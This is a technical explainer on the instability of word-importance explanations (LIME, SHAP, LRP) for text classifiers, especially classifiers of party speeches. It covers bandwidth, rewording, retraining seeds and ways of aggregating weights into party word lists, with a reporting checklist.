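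Explainers also differ in how they handle a word that occurs more than once. By default, LIME removes all occurrences together, whereas DIANNA, which calls the LIME library, treats each occurrence separately. Two researchers who both report "LIME with default settings" could therefore have used different procedures.

The two procedures agree if every occurrence adds the same amount to the classifier's output, but disagree sharply if one occurrence is enough to produce the full effect. For example, a classifier might return 1 if "taxes" appears anywhere in a speech and 0 otherwise. If a long speech uses the word ten times, removing all ten occurrences together gives "taxes" a weight of 1. If LIME treats them separately, the approximations for a large bandwidth give each occurrence a weight of 6 / (11 × 12), or about 0.05, because most of LIME's altered copies of the speech still contain at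 least one of the others. The ten weights add up to only 0.45. In a classifier with more rules, a word that occurs once and has a tenth of the effect would rank above each occurrence of "taxes".

### Settings that can change a word's sign

At LIME's default bandwidth ν of 0.25, a copy that has lost half its words counts half as much as the original. At a bandwidth of 0.1, it counts about 1.4% as much.

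Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth ν. The weight was negative when ν was about 0.1 and positive when ν was above 0.2, so the sign changes near the default bandwidth.

In an invented classifier, for example, "fair" lowers the probability of a conservative party by 0.10 when "taxes" is also present and raises it by 0.20 when "taxes" is absent. For a speech with both words, a very small bandwidth makes LIME rely on copies with few words removed. Most of these still contain "taxes", so the weight of "fair" is close to −0.10. If LIME instead counted all possible copies equally, half would lack "taxes", and the weight would be +0.05. Both signs correctly describe the classifier, but only the negative one describes its response to "fair" in the speech as given. It therefore makes sense to compute the ranking at two or three bandwidths and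 drop any word whose weight changes sign.

The ranking can also depend on whether the tool explains probabilities or logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. LIME explains probabilities, while Interpreto explains logits by default. Suppose "immigration" raises the Freedom Party's logit and leaves the Social Democrats' unchanged. The word then has no effect in an explanation of the Social Democrats' logit but a negative weight in an explanation of their probability, because the probabilities of all parties must sum to 1.

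### Rewording the speech

Some researchers replace a few words in the text, keeping its meaning and predicted label, and check whether the other words keep their ranks. The 2023 study by Burger and colleagues did this with film reviews and three BERT-type classifiers. After rewording, 72% to 75% of the top five words stayed in the top five, compared with 82% to 83% in the reruns on unchanged reviews. Rewording affected the order more; for BERT, the rank correlation between the two top fives fell from 0.52 to 0.31.

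The researchers had selected these rewordings because they disturbed the ranking. When they replaced words at random with similar ones, 78% to 84% of the top five words stayed, hardly fewer than in a plain rerun. Random replacements changed the ranking more in texts of about eleven tokens, where 72% to 79% of the top two words stayed, against 87% to 93% in reruns. An ordinary paraphrase of a long speech may therefore change the ranking little more than sampling noise does, while the ranking for a tweet is more fragile.

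In one of their examples, a political tweet from a hate speech detection dataset, replacing "think" with "thinking" moved "thinking" from fifth place to first and "liberals" from first to second. But the tweet already contained "thinking", so the word then occurred twice. If LIME removes both occurrences together, the word's weight could rise for that reason alone.

In a 2025 follow-up, Burger and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the similarity measure. They used the gender-bias texts and symptom descriptions from the 2023 study, with DistilBERT as the classifier. For each measure, they counted how often they could find a rewording that brought the similarity between the word rankings before and after rewording down to 50%. They then rescored the successful rewordings, counting a replaced word and its substitute as a partial match if their meanings were close. Spearman's footrule,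 one of the measures in the table, adds up how many places each word has moved.

| Similarity measure | Gender bias | Gender bias, synonyms credited | Symptoms | Symptoms, synonyms credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

LIME looks very unstable when measured by the plain Jaccard index, but fairly robust on the same kinds of text when measured by RBO with p = 0.9. Much of the gap comes from the replaced words themselves. If synonyms replace two words in a top-five list and nothing else changes, the two lists share three of seven distinct words, which gives a Jaccard index of only 0.43.

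The lower rates in the synonym columns may be too favourable to LIME, because the researchers rescored rewordings they had chosen under the plain measures. A search aimed at the adjusted measures might find worse ones, since changing the search can raise the success rate. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) report that a different search raised it from 13% to 35% for the symptom descriptions and RBO with p = 0.9, at the same 50% threshold.

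Burger and Walter also found cases where a single replacement was enough to change the ranking. Changing "really" to "truly" in a patient's message lowered the similarity between the rankings to 49.1%, measured by RBO with p = 0.5. This measure gives half its weight to the top word, so swapping the first two words is enough to lower the score to 50%. Other replacements did not keep the meaning. One moved a rash from the patient's knees to the hips, and a different ranking after such a change does not show a flaw in LIME.

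"Same meaning" is harder to define in political language. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax in the United States, but the second is a slogan of its opponents. Replacing one with the other should change a party classifier's output and its word weights. Treating synonyms as the same word would hide the difference that a political scientist wants to study. For a party word list, it is safer to replace only words with no obvious partisan association, compare the ranks of the words that both versions contain, and compare the result with a rerun that has no replacements.

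### What a published ranking should state

A ranking of political words needs enough detail for someone else to ask the same question of the same classifier:

- how the researcher prepared the training texts, including capitals, stemming or lemmatising, the name and version of any stop-word list, the longest phrase used, and any names removed
- how the classifier handles speeches longer than its limit, and whether the explainer received the full speech or the shortened one
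- the explainer's name and version, and its rule for splitting text into words
- whether it deletes words or masks them, with which placeholder, and whether it removes all occurrences together
- the bandwidth, and whether it is on the scale of the LIME library's code or of the formula
- the number of copies and the random seed, because Interpreto makes only 100 copies by default, far fewer than LIME
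- the label, and whether the weights refer to probabilities, log-odds or logits
- the number of words requested
- the weights themselves next to the ranks, with their spread over repeated runs
- which words kept their sign and approximate place when the researcher changed the settings that had no clear justification

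## Does a retrained classifier give the same words?

A fine-tuned transformer often gives different words when it is retrained. Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same speeches with different random seeds produces two different classifiers. The seed determines the starting values of the classification head (the final layers, which predict the party from BERT's output), the order of the training speeches, and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step to reduce overfitting. The two classifiers can be equally accurate and still rely on different words. This variation adds to the sampling noise that LIME shows on a single fixed classifier.

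Statisticians call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Can we Agree?* (2023) traces the term to Leo Breiman, who took it in 2001 from a Kurosawa film that shows one crime from four perspectives. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest one available:

R = {f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the class of models considered, L is the error, f* is the best model and ε is the tolerance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs, in specific cases, that noisy data tend to allow many models with nearly equal error. Party labels are noisy in this sense, because a speaker's party is often hard to tell from a single speech.

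### Two interchangeable slogans

Suppose the members of one party use the slogans "work pays" and "fair start" in every speech, and nobody else uses either. A classifier computes z = a·[work pays] + b·[fair start] − 2, where each bracket equals 1 if the slogan is present and 0 if it is absent. The logistic formula then turns z into the probability that the speaker belongs to that party. Training raises a and b until they add up to 4, which gives speeches with both slogans a probability of 88% and speeches with neither 12%.

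Each training step adds the same amount to a and b because the two slogans occur in exactly the same speeches. Any difference between their random starting values therefore remains after training. The table shows three runs, with starting values exaggerated to keep the numbers round. The scores come from leave-one-out deletion on a speech with both slogans, and the Shapley values are the same.

| Run | a and b at the start | a and b at the end | Score of "work pays" | Score of "fair start" |
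|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and −2 | 4 and 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 and 2 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

These classifiers give different predictions only for texts that contain one slogan without the other. Perturbation creates such texts, but real speeches contain both slogans or neither, so no test on real speeches could distinguish the classifiers.

A ridge penalty would remove the difference, since it splits the effect evenly between two such phrases. Logistic regression with this penalty has a single best solution, so every seed gives the same coefficients. Fine-tuning a transformer isn't guaranteed to give the same result with every seed, and a real speech contains many more than two phrases that can substitute for each other.

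Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful (follow the model's own order), stable (survive retraining) and complete (rank every pair of features) at once. If one run relies more on "work pays" and another on "fair start", a faithful ranking has to reverse the two phrases between runs, so it isn't stable. Declaring a tie avoids the reversal but leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof assumes only that retraining can produce both orders. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

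### Two hundred French news classifiers

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, using 10,000 articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, half news and half opinion. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT with 110 million parameters, 200 times on 8,000 of these articles, each time with a different seed.

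The models' accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The researchers looked for groups of models whose best and worst members did not differ significantly in accuracy. The 100 most accurate models, at 95.4% to 96.6%, formed one such group. The researchers compared explanations only for texts that all the models in a group labelled the same way.

The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed, until every token has a share. LRP is not a perturbation method. It deletes no words and uses no random sampling, so any variation in the scores comes from the models.

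For two short news texts, of 49 and 51 tokens, the researchers joined the scores from 50 explanations into one list and the scores from another 50 into a second, then correlated the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times with different selections. The correlation would be 1 if the explanations were identical and 0 if they were random.

| Models compared | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
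| 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 50 most accurate | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 50 closest in accuracy | 0.12 | 0.34 |

For the 100 most accurate models, the bootstrap intervals were 0.07 to 0.23 for one text and 0.35 to 0.49 for the other. So the explanations had something in common, but not much, and how much depended on the text. Two texts are too few to show what is typical.

The paper also shows explanations for one passage about a parliamentary motion, which three models trained with different seeds all classified correctly. Two of the models put most weight on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks. The third put most weight on words such as "partis" (parties), "gouvernement" (government) and "l'Union européenne" (the European Union). A political scientist who had trained only the third model might have concluded that news classifiers rely on mentions of political actors.

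The researchers also trained a simpler baseline, a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features such as the shares of adjectives, numbers and negations. It reached only 88.9% accuracy but gave the same explanation every time. They then tried to improve it with what CamemBERT had learned, keeping the words that ranked among the top hundred in at least five of ten retrained models. The news words included weekdays, "AFP" (the news agency) and "précise" (specifies), while the opinion words included "désastre" (disaster), "bref" (in short) and the exclamation mark. The news list also included "parking", which the researchers suspected was a quirk of the data.

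They derived nine new features from these lists by hand. Accuracy on RTBF articles rose to 89.6%, which was not a significant gain. On articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, it rose from 76.8% to 80.6%, while the best CamemBERT model reached 90.5% on *Le Soir*. Words that many retrained models share can therefore point to patterns that hold beyond one outlet, at least after a person has interpreted the words.

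Bogaert and colleagues conclude that explaining a single model is not enough and may be arbitrary, and that researchers need to describe how explanations vary across equally good models. They limit this conclusion to one task, one type of model and one explanation method. They do not settle whether the variation makes explanations less plausible, since human annotators might disagree just as much about which words matter.

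### What carries over to LIME and SHAP

The correlations for LRP can't be applied directly to perturbation methods. LRP scores depend on how a network computes its output, so two networks that gave the same output for every possible text could still get different scores. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the outputs and would give such networks the same word weights, apart from sampling noise. Retraining could therefore affect them less than LRP, but it could also affect them more, because equally accurate models may disagree most about the altered texts that perturbation creates.

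The design of the experiment does carry over. A researcher can retrain the classifier many times, keep the equally accurate models and compare them on texts where they agree. With LIME, the researcher would also have to rerun the explanation on each model to see how much of the difference between models is sampling noise.

An early test with KernelSHAP found moderate agreement. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained each of four BERT-type models twice on each of four datasets, with different initial values. They compared the top quarter of tokens, ranked by KernelSHAP, in texts that both versions gave the same label. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 and averaged 0.65, which means that two lists of equal length share about 79% of their words. These figures include KernelSHAP's own sampling noise. The researchers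 suggest redundancy as one cause of the differences, as when several words in a film review praise the film.

Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens may give more consistent results. In one comparison in *More Than Words* (2021), two versions of a model had the same highest-scoring quarter of sentences for 53% of texts, but never the same highest-scoring quarter of tokens. However, a perfect match is easier with sentences because a text has far fewer of them, and on one dataset of Wikipedia texts, tokens were more stable than sentences.

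In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict from the wording of a school test question whether it favours girls or boys of equal ability. Models trained with two different seeds each explained 33% of the variation, but their SHAP word weights had a correlation of only 0.66. For a second version of the model, which predicted categories, both seeds explained 31% and the correlation was 0.60. These correlations are well above those for the French articles, but SHAP may not be the reason, because the task, model and texts also differed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which used education data rather than text, found that both the explainer's randomness and the model's initial values caused a lot of variation in LIME and SHAP scores.

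### Which texts give unstable explanations

In his master's thesis from the same university in Louvain, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, Loncour (2025) looked for the causes. He again used LRP and 100 retrained models per task, and correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the other models. This gives higher numbers than correlating individual explanations with each other, because if two explanations typically correlate at r, each correlates with the average of many others at roughly √r. A score of 0.5 on his measure therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25 between two individual models' explanations.

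Loncour began with artificial ten-word sentences in which the name "John" or "James" determined the label. The correlations were close to 1, and every model gave the name the highest score. Explanations were slightly less stable for 50-word sentences, because each extra word received a small, noisy score. Shuffling the words in the short sentences also reduced stability slightly.

Removing the distinguishing name from one class had a much larger effect. When one class contained "John" and the other had no such name, explanations for the second class scored about 0.6 on average and as low as 0.45, although the models still classified almost perfectly. A party classifier could have the same problem if it recognised one party by its slogans and the other by the absence of those slogans. Each retraining might then give the same words for the first party but different words for the second.

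On shortened RTBF articles, explanations were more stable for news than for opinion. Loncour had expected the opposite, because opinion pieces use more expressive language. He suggests that they may contain so many strong markers that different models can rely on different ones, but he did not test this. Explanations for film reviews scored only about 0.5, no better than those for the artificial sentences without a telltale word. The models were less accurate on the reviews than on the RTBF articles (87.5% against 90.9%), but the explanations were about equally stable overall, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a retrained model will give the same words.

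Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, found that word order affected stability least, the class more, and the task most. They added a task in which models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts with 99.8% accuracy. Stability on this task differed significantly from stability on the RTBF articles. They attribute the difference to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary, but the texts also differed in length and language.

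The stability of explanations also depends on how much of the network is retrained. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared full fine-tuning of CamemBERT with training only its classification head in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*. Freezing the rest of the network gave much more stable explanations. For one short text, the top seven words from 100 seeds of the frozen version included only ten different words, while those from the fully fine-tuned models covered most of the text. Freezing can also reduce accuracy, which is worth measuring before choosing it for stability.

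### When the variation matters

If run 1 relies on "work pays" and run 2 on "fair start", their word lists can both be correct and still differ, because the classifiers themselves differ. Someone auditing a classifier already in use needs to explain only that classifier, so what another seed would have produced doesn't matter.

The variation does undermine claims about the parties. In the example, "work pays" and "fair start" separate the parties equally well, but a list from run 1 leaves one of them out. A researcher who concluded that "work pays" distinguishes the party and "fair start" does not would be reporting an effect of the random seed. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) makes the same argument about business research. It applied SHAP to the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and found that the ranks of a nontrivial share of the features differed substantially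 between models. Even a very accurate model may show only one of many ways to predict the outcome.

### Averaging over retrained models

The usual remedy is to explain the same speech with many retrained models and average each word's weights. Averaging runs 1 and 2 gives both slogans 0.38, a tie, which correctly reflects how well each separates the parties. Caraker and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging for SHAP and give a formula for the number of models:

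M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

Δ is the gap between two features' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. The constant, 1.645², corresponds to a 5% error rate. For a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.03, a researcher would need to average 25 models. Interchangeable words should stay tied however many models the researcher averages.

Maeda and Lu estimated the benefit of averaging with the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of k models as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between two of them. Averaging two models raised their reliability figures from 0.66 to 0.80 and from 0.60 to 0.75. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take about 23 models for the first French text and six for the second. Averaging did less for a model that had learned little. When Maeda and Lu compared Native American with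 white students, the model explained 4% of the variation and the estimated reliability was only 0.21.

Averaging a word's weight across retrained models gives its weight in a committee that averages the models' probabilities, just as a random forest's weights are the averages of its trees' weights. This is exact for Shapley values, and for LIME if every model scores the same altered copies and the surrogate includes every word. A researcher can therefore build this committee, measure its accuracy and use the averaged weights to explain it. Averaging ranks or absolute weights does not generally give the committee's ranks or absolute weights.

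The average can hide how the models differ. If half the models used only "work pays" and half only "fair start", the averages would be the same as if every model used both equally. In their paper on stability metrics, Bogaert and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations form such clusters, but do not settle it. Publishing the spread of each word's weight across models, or the share of models that rank the word in the top ten, would at least show the disagreement.

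*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) adds that averaging may only replace the choice among models with a choice among groups of models, since many different groups can fit the data equally well. Averaging 25 BERT models might give a different word list from averaging 25 random forests, even if each list is stable when its models are retrained. Models retrained with a new seed also learn from the same speeches, so words that are merely associated with holding the majority could stay at the top of the averaged list.

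## How are weights from single speeches turned into a party's word list?

A LIME weight describes how one word affected the classifier's prediction for one speech. "Tax cuts" might have a weight of 0.20 in a short speech, 0.04 in a long one where other phrases supply the same evidence, and a negative weight in a third. Because none of these weights describes the party as a whole, a researcher has to combine thousands of them to get the party's word list, and different ways of combining them can put quite different words at the top.

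Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a surrogate can describe a classifier well near one text and badly elsewhere, since words that matter in general may not matter in a given text, and vice versa. Weights from different texts also lack a common scale. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that the size of the weights depends on the number of words in the explanation and the probability the surrogate has to reproduce. A weight of 0.05 could be the largest in one speech and the ninth largest in another.

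### The Swedish debates

The study of the Swedish parliament by Saynova and colleagues is a useful example because it describes every step from speech to list. They began with 104,842 speeches by Social Democrats and 62,160 by Moderates. They discarded speeches under 50 words, which were mostly procedural, and sampled the rest to get equal numbers from each party. This left 108,169 speeches for training, 12,019 for testing and 2,000 for the explanations.

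To blank out references to parties and politicians, they searched for the stems of party names and for words that an existing set of language tags marks as people on the political spectrum. They knew this rule would miss some references, and several of those appear in the final lists.

Logistic regression on single words was almost as accurate as BERT (76.9% against 78.4%). It did worse on two-word phrases (73.2%) and three-word phrases (69.4%), and combining all three lengths was no better than using single words alone. So a list of single words leaves out little of what logistic regression could use. BERT may also rely on word order and context, which such a list cannot show.

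### From 2,000 explanations to two lists

Saynova and colleagues built the lists from the BERT classifier as follows:

1. Run LIME on the 2,000 speeches, using 5,000 altered copies of each.
2. For every correctly classified speech, keep the ten words with the largest weights, positive or negative.
3. Put each word on one party's list if its weight is positive and on the other's if it is negative. A word with both kinds of weight goes on both lists.
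4. Drop words that occur in two or fewer speeches.
5. Sort each list.

BERT classified 1,599 of these speeches correctly, so the second step yields at most 15,990 weights. The Moderates' list had 2,043 words and the Social Democrats' had 2,085. The fourth step cut these to 1,456 and 1,334 by removing words found in only one or two speeches, which made up almost a third of all entries.

The researchers tried two ways of sorting. The first divides a word's total weight by the number of times it occurs:

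hⱼ = (1/mⱼ) × Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in speech i, and mⱼ is how often the word occurs in the explained speeches.

The second uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word by the contexts in which it appears. The embeddings came from a model trained on a separate Swedish corpus, where the researchers expected political terms to appear in distinctive contexts and so have similar embeddings. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then sorted the words by their position along it. The LIME weights determine which words are on the list but don't affect this ranking.

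The table gives the words in English translation.

| Place | Moderates, average weight | Moderates, embedding axis | Social Democrats, average weight | Social Democrats, embedding axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left-wing government | expenditure area | the deliberation | the budget bill |
| 2 | poverty alleviation | the budget bill | Moderate-led | labour market policy |
| 3 | benefits dependency | employment tax credit | KD (Christian Democrats) | a name for the Moderates |
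| 4 | of peace | unemployment insurance | the tax cuts | youth unemployment |
| 5 | able to work | tax increases | the bourgeois (parties) | tax cuts |
| Third from last | as | high quality | have | together |
| Second from last | one ("ett") | beautiful | of | u |
| Last | one ("en") | classic | for | lady |

The two methods' top five lists have no words in common for either party, although "skattesänkningarna" (the tax cuts) and "skattesänkningar" (tax cuts) are forms of the same word. Both methods rank ordinary words at the bottom, but only the average puts stop words last.

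Three of the five Social Democratic words with the highest average weight refer to opponents: "Moderate-led", "KD" and "the bourgeois". The top Moderate word, "left-wing government", also refers to opponents. These words may help a classifier a great deal, but they mostly show that the parties talk about each other. The top Social Democratic word, "the deliberation", looks procedural.

"Budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill) ranks second for the Moderates and first for the Social Democrats on the embedding axis. It qualified for each list by being among the top ten words of at least one speech, and it ranked high on both because the axis measures what kind of word it is. Its high rank therefore doesn't mean that it strongly affects predictions for either party.

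Averaging can also hide differences in the sign of a word's weights. Suppose "budget bill" had a weight of +0.05 in 20 speeches and −0.05 in 20 others. The signed average over all 40 would be zero, as if the classifier ignored the word. The average of the absolute weights would be 0.05, but it would not show which party the word pointed to. Splitting the weights by sign, as the Swedish study did, keeps both uses, but a reader who sees only one party's list will not know that the word is also on the other.

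### Average or total

A word's rank can depend heavily on the sorting rule. In an invented example, "quotas" occurs in three speeches, with a weight of 0.20 in each, and "also" occurs in 1,000, with a weight of 0.02 in each. Both words occur once per speech and make the top ten every time.

| | "quotas" | "also" |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total weight | 0.60 | 20 |
| Square root of the total | 0.77 | 4.47 |

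"Quotas" ranks first by average weight and "also" ranks first by total weight. Both rankings are correct because "quotas" has a large effect on a few speeches and "also" has a small effect on many.

The average also depends on what the total weight is divided by. If "also" made the top ten in only 100 of its 1,000 speeches, its average over those 100 would still be 0.02, but its average over all 1,000 would be 0.002. Van der Linden and colleagues divide by the number of texts in which a word has a weight. Saynova and colleagues divide by all the word's occurrences, which helps explain why stop words were at the very bottom of their lists.

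Read literally, the Swedish formula also penalises repetition within a speech. Saynova kept LIME's default of one weight per distinct word, so if a speaker used a word five times, the formula would divide that word's single weight by five.

### Rare words and stop words

Ranking words by their average weight favours rare words, partly because an average of three weights is much noisier than an average of 1,000. Among hundreds of rare words, some will have high averages by chance. The classifier may also contribute. *Computational Analysis of Gender Depiction in the Comedias of Calderón* (2024), a study of Spanish plays, notes that many infrequent words occur only in male or only in female speech, so a classifier could treat them as highly informative. The usual remedy is to keep only the most frequent words or those in a middle range of frequency.

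*Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) used a method much like the Swedish one to describe types of web page. It kept the top words of each correctly classified text and averaged their scores, but repeated the whole process 100 times with new training runs and new data splits. For informational pages, the ten words with the highest averages before filtering included "lollies", "verdant" and "exaggerating". Each of the ten had been selected in only one to three of the 100 runs, while "abstract", selected in 98, ranked 45th.

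The researchers then kept only words selected in at least 70% of runs. To find 100 such words for a class, they had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. Part of this instability comes from the changing splits, because a rare word can be selected only when a text containing it is among those explained. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's internal gradients, so the figures don't carry over directly to LIME. Still, a single run of the Swedish procedure could not have revealed the same problem.

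Totals, by contrast, favor common words, because a word like "the" can reach a high total from tiny weights in thousands of texts. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read scanned documents, counted how often each word was in the top 1% by score. Stop words dominated in every dataset and task, so the problem still appears in recent work.

Which rule describes the classifier better depends partly on the test. Van der Linden and colleagues ranked words by LIME weights in 3,000 review sentences labelled positive or negative and in newsgroup posts on 20 topics. They then removed the highest-ranked words from each text and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Removing words in the total rule's order lowered the probability only slightly more than removing random words, while using the average rule's order lowered it clearly more.

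They also tried multiplying the total-based score by a factor that shrinks when a word's weights are spread over many labels. This worked best on the 20 topics, so it may suit a parliament with many parties.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found the reverse, with averaging doing worst. They used Anchor, a method that marks a word as an "anchor" if keeping it in place usually preserves the prediction while other words change. For toy reviews that the classifier labelled "not spam", the total rule's top ten included "not", "but", "it", "the" and "broke". The average rule gave words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths".

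A difference between the tests probably explains much of the conflict. Van der Linden and colleagues removed words from every text, so they tested the whole ranking. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 words on the final list and left texts without those words unchanged. A list of 20 words that each occur once can hardly do well on the second test, however strong their effects. The second test is closer to what a reader needs from a published list, so a rare-word filter is nearly essential if the list uses averages.

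Mor and colleagues propose a compromise. With their default setting, it ranks words by

score = 2 × (the word's share of all anchor occurrences) − (its share of all other occurrences)

Suppose "the" makes up 4% of anchors and 6% of other occurrences, while "waste" makes up 2% of anchors and 0.1% of other occurrences. "The" scores 0.02 and "waste" scores 0.039. A word that occurs once, as one of 5,000 anchors, scores only 0.0004. A researcher could adapt the rule to LIME by counting a word as an anchor whenever it appears in the top ten, but the adapted rule would still need testing on speeches.

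A party's word list would tell readers more if it also gave, for each word, the share of speeches containing it in which it ranked in the top ten. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) report a similar statistic for a model that predicts income from census data. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value, the default summary in common SHAP software, but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a lower mean (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%.

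### How SP-LIME chooses speeches

Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed their own way of moving from single predictions to the whole classifier, called SP-LIME (submodular pick). It selects a small set of texts for a person to read, each with its LIME explanation. The score of a word is

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

The square root leaves the order of the words unchanged but narrows the gaps. In the example above, "also" has 33 times the total of "quotas" but only about six times the score.

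SP-LIME first picks the text whose explanation has the highest sum of word scores. It then repeatedly adds the text whose words not yet shown have the highest total score. It uses this greedy search because finding the best possible set is too slow for large collections. The result always covers at least 63% as much as the best set would.

Saynova and colleagues used SP-LIME to pick 20 speeches. Eight of the ten words in the first explanation were stop words: "is", two forms of "the", "as", "we" with and without a capital, "to" and "you". The other two were "NATO membership" and "the coalition government". Stop words have high totals because they occur in so many speeches, so SP-LIME first picks a speech with many of them in its explanation.

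Once SP-LIME has shown the common words, they no longer count when it picks later speeches. This would explain why the twelfth speech had more political words, including "middle income earner", "deregulations" and "tax cuts".

Whether the stop words are a defect depends on the purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to expose classifiers that rely on the wrong words. One of their classifiers distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, partly by using "Posting", a word from the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. When the researchers asked online workers to mark irrelevant words for deletion, the retrained classifiers improved more on new websites if SP-LIME had chosen the posts than if they had been chosen at random. Saynova and colleagues wanted political vocabulary, so the same preference for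 common words was a drawback for them. But a list that leaves out "also" may omit a word the classifier uses.

### What the top-ten limit and the missing errors can change

Saynova and colleagues did not measure how much their lists depend on the top-ten limit or on leaving out misclassified speeches. The following calculations illustrate how these choices could change the lists.

Suppose a word occurs once in each of three speeches, with a weight of about 0.030, and is so close to tenth place that it has an even chance of making each top ten. Its average over all three occurrences would be 0 in one run out of eight, 0.010 in three, 0.020 in three and 0.030 in one. Without the top-ten limit, it would be close to 0.030 every time. A small amount of sampling noise in LIME can therefore remove a rare word that would otherwise rank high on the list.

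A word in 1,000 speeches with the same weight and the same odds would make the top ten about 500 times, give or take 16. Its average would stay near 0.015, so the top-ten limit halves its score but hardly makes it less stable. Keeping the weights of all words would avoid both effects, but there would be far more small, noisy weights to combine.

Leaving out misclassified speeches adds no noise while the classifier stays the same, because the same speeches are left out each time. Retraining can change which speeches are left out. If it lowers the probability of a speech's correct party from 51% to 49%, that speech is left out and all ten of its words lose a weight. A word found in only three speeches may lose a third of its evidence this way.

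Leaving out misclassified speeches also removes evidence against a word. If "tax cuts" pushes 30 speeches towards the Social Democrats, but Moderates gave ten of them and the classifier gets those ten wrong, the list would draw on only the other 20. Saynova and colleagues note that the same procedure can run on the misclassified speeches instead. A second list, built from those 401 speeches, would show which words misled the classifier.

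### Are speeches with political words easier to classify?

Saynova and colleagues also used the embedding axis to sort whole explanations. They added up the positions of the ten words in each speech's explanation, so a positive sum meant mostly political words and a negative sum meant mostly general ones.

| Words in the explanation | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly political | 186 | 25 | 88% |
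| Mostly general | 1,413 | 376 | 79% |

The first group has only 211 speeches, so the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly 84% to 93%. The nine-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance if the speeches are independent, but speeches by the same member may not be.

It is less clear whether relying more on political words makes the classifier more accurate. Speeches in a budget debate may be easier to classify by party than those in other debates and also contain more political words, in which case relying more on those words would not improve accuracy. Saynova and colleagues report only a correlation and point out that few speeches had mostly political explanations.

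For 89% of the speeches, LIME's explanation consisted mostly of general words. The words at the top of the lists, such as taxes and unemployment, are therefore not typical of what LIME found in a single speech.

### Reading the words in context

As a last step, Saynova and colleagues search for the listed words and read the passages around them. This suits rarer terms, since a common word like "for" appears in too many passages to read them all.

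The researchers print two passages for "arbetsmarknadspolitik" (labour market policy). One lists a new labour market policy among several measures to solve a problem, and the other argues that some people will need special support to find work. They see both as calls for more regulation of the labour market, which is typical of the Social Democrats.

Two passages are weak evidence, and the speaker in the first also calls for a good business climate, as a Moderate might. A stricter check would be to mix passages from both parties, hide the names and ask readers to guess each speaker's party. If they did no better than chance, the immediate context would not explain why the word separates the parties.

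Reading passages can reveal that a word has two uses, as with the budget bill, or that it belongs to parliamentary procedure, but it cannot show that BERT responds to the policy a human reader finds in the passage. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's surrogate does not fully match the classifier and left measuring the faithfulness of their lists to future work.

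## Do different methods pick the same political words?

Different methods usually agree on a few names and slogans but rank most other words differently. Political scientists were ranking party words by simple counts years before BERT existed. These rankings are a useful baseline because they do not require a classifier, perturbed copies or a random seed.

### Ranking words by counting them

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compares several count-based rankings of words in US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. The simplest method subtracts a word's share of all Republican words from its share of all Democratic words. It ranked "to" first for the Democrats and "the" first for the Republicans. Very common words rank highest because even a small chance difference in how often senators say "the" is large compared with the total use of a word like "infant".

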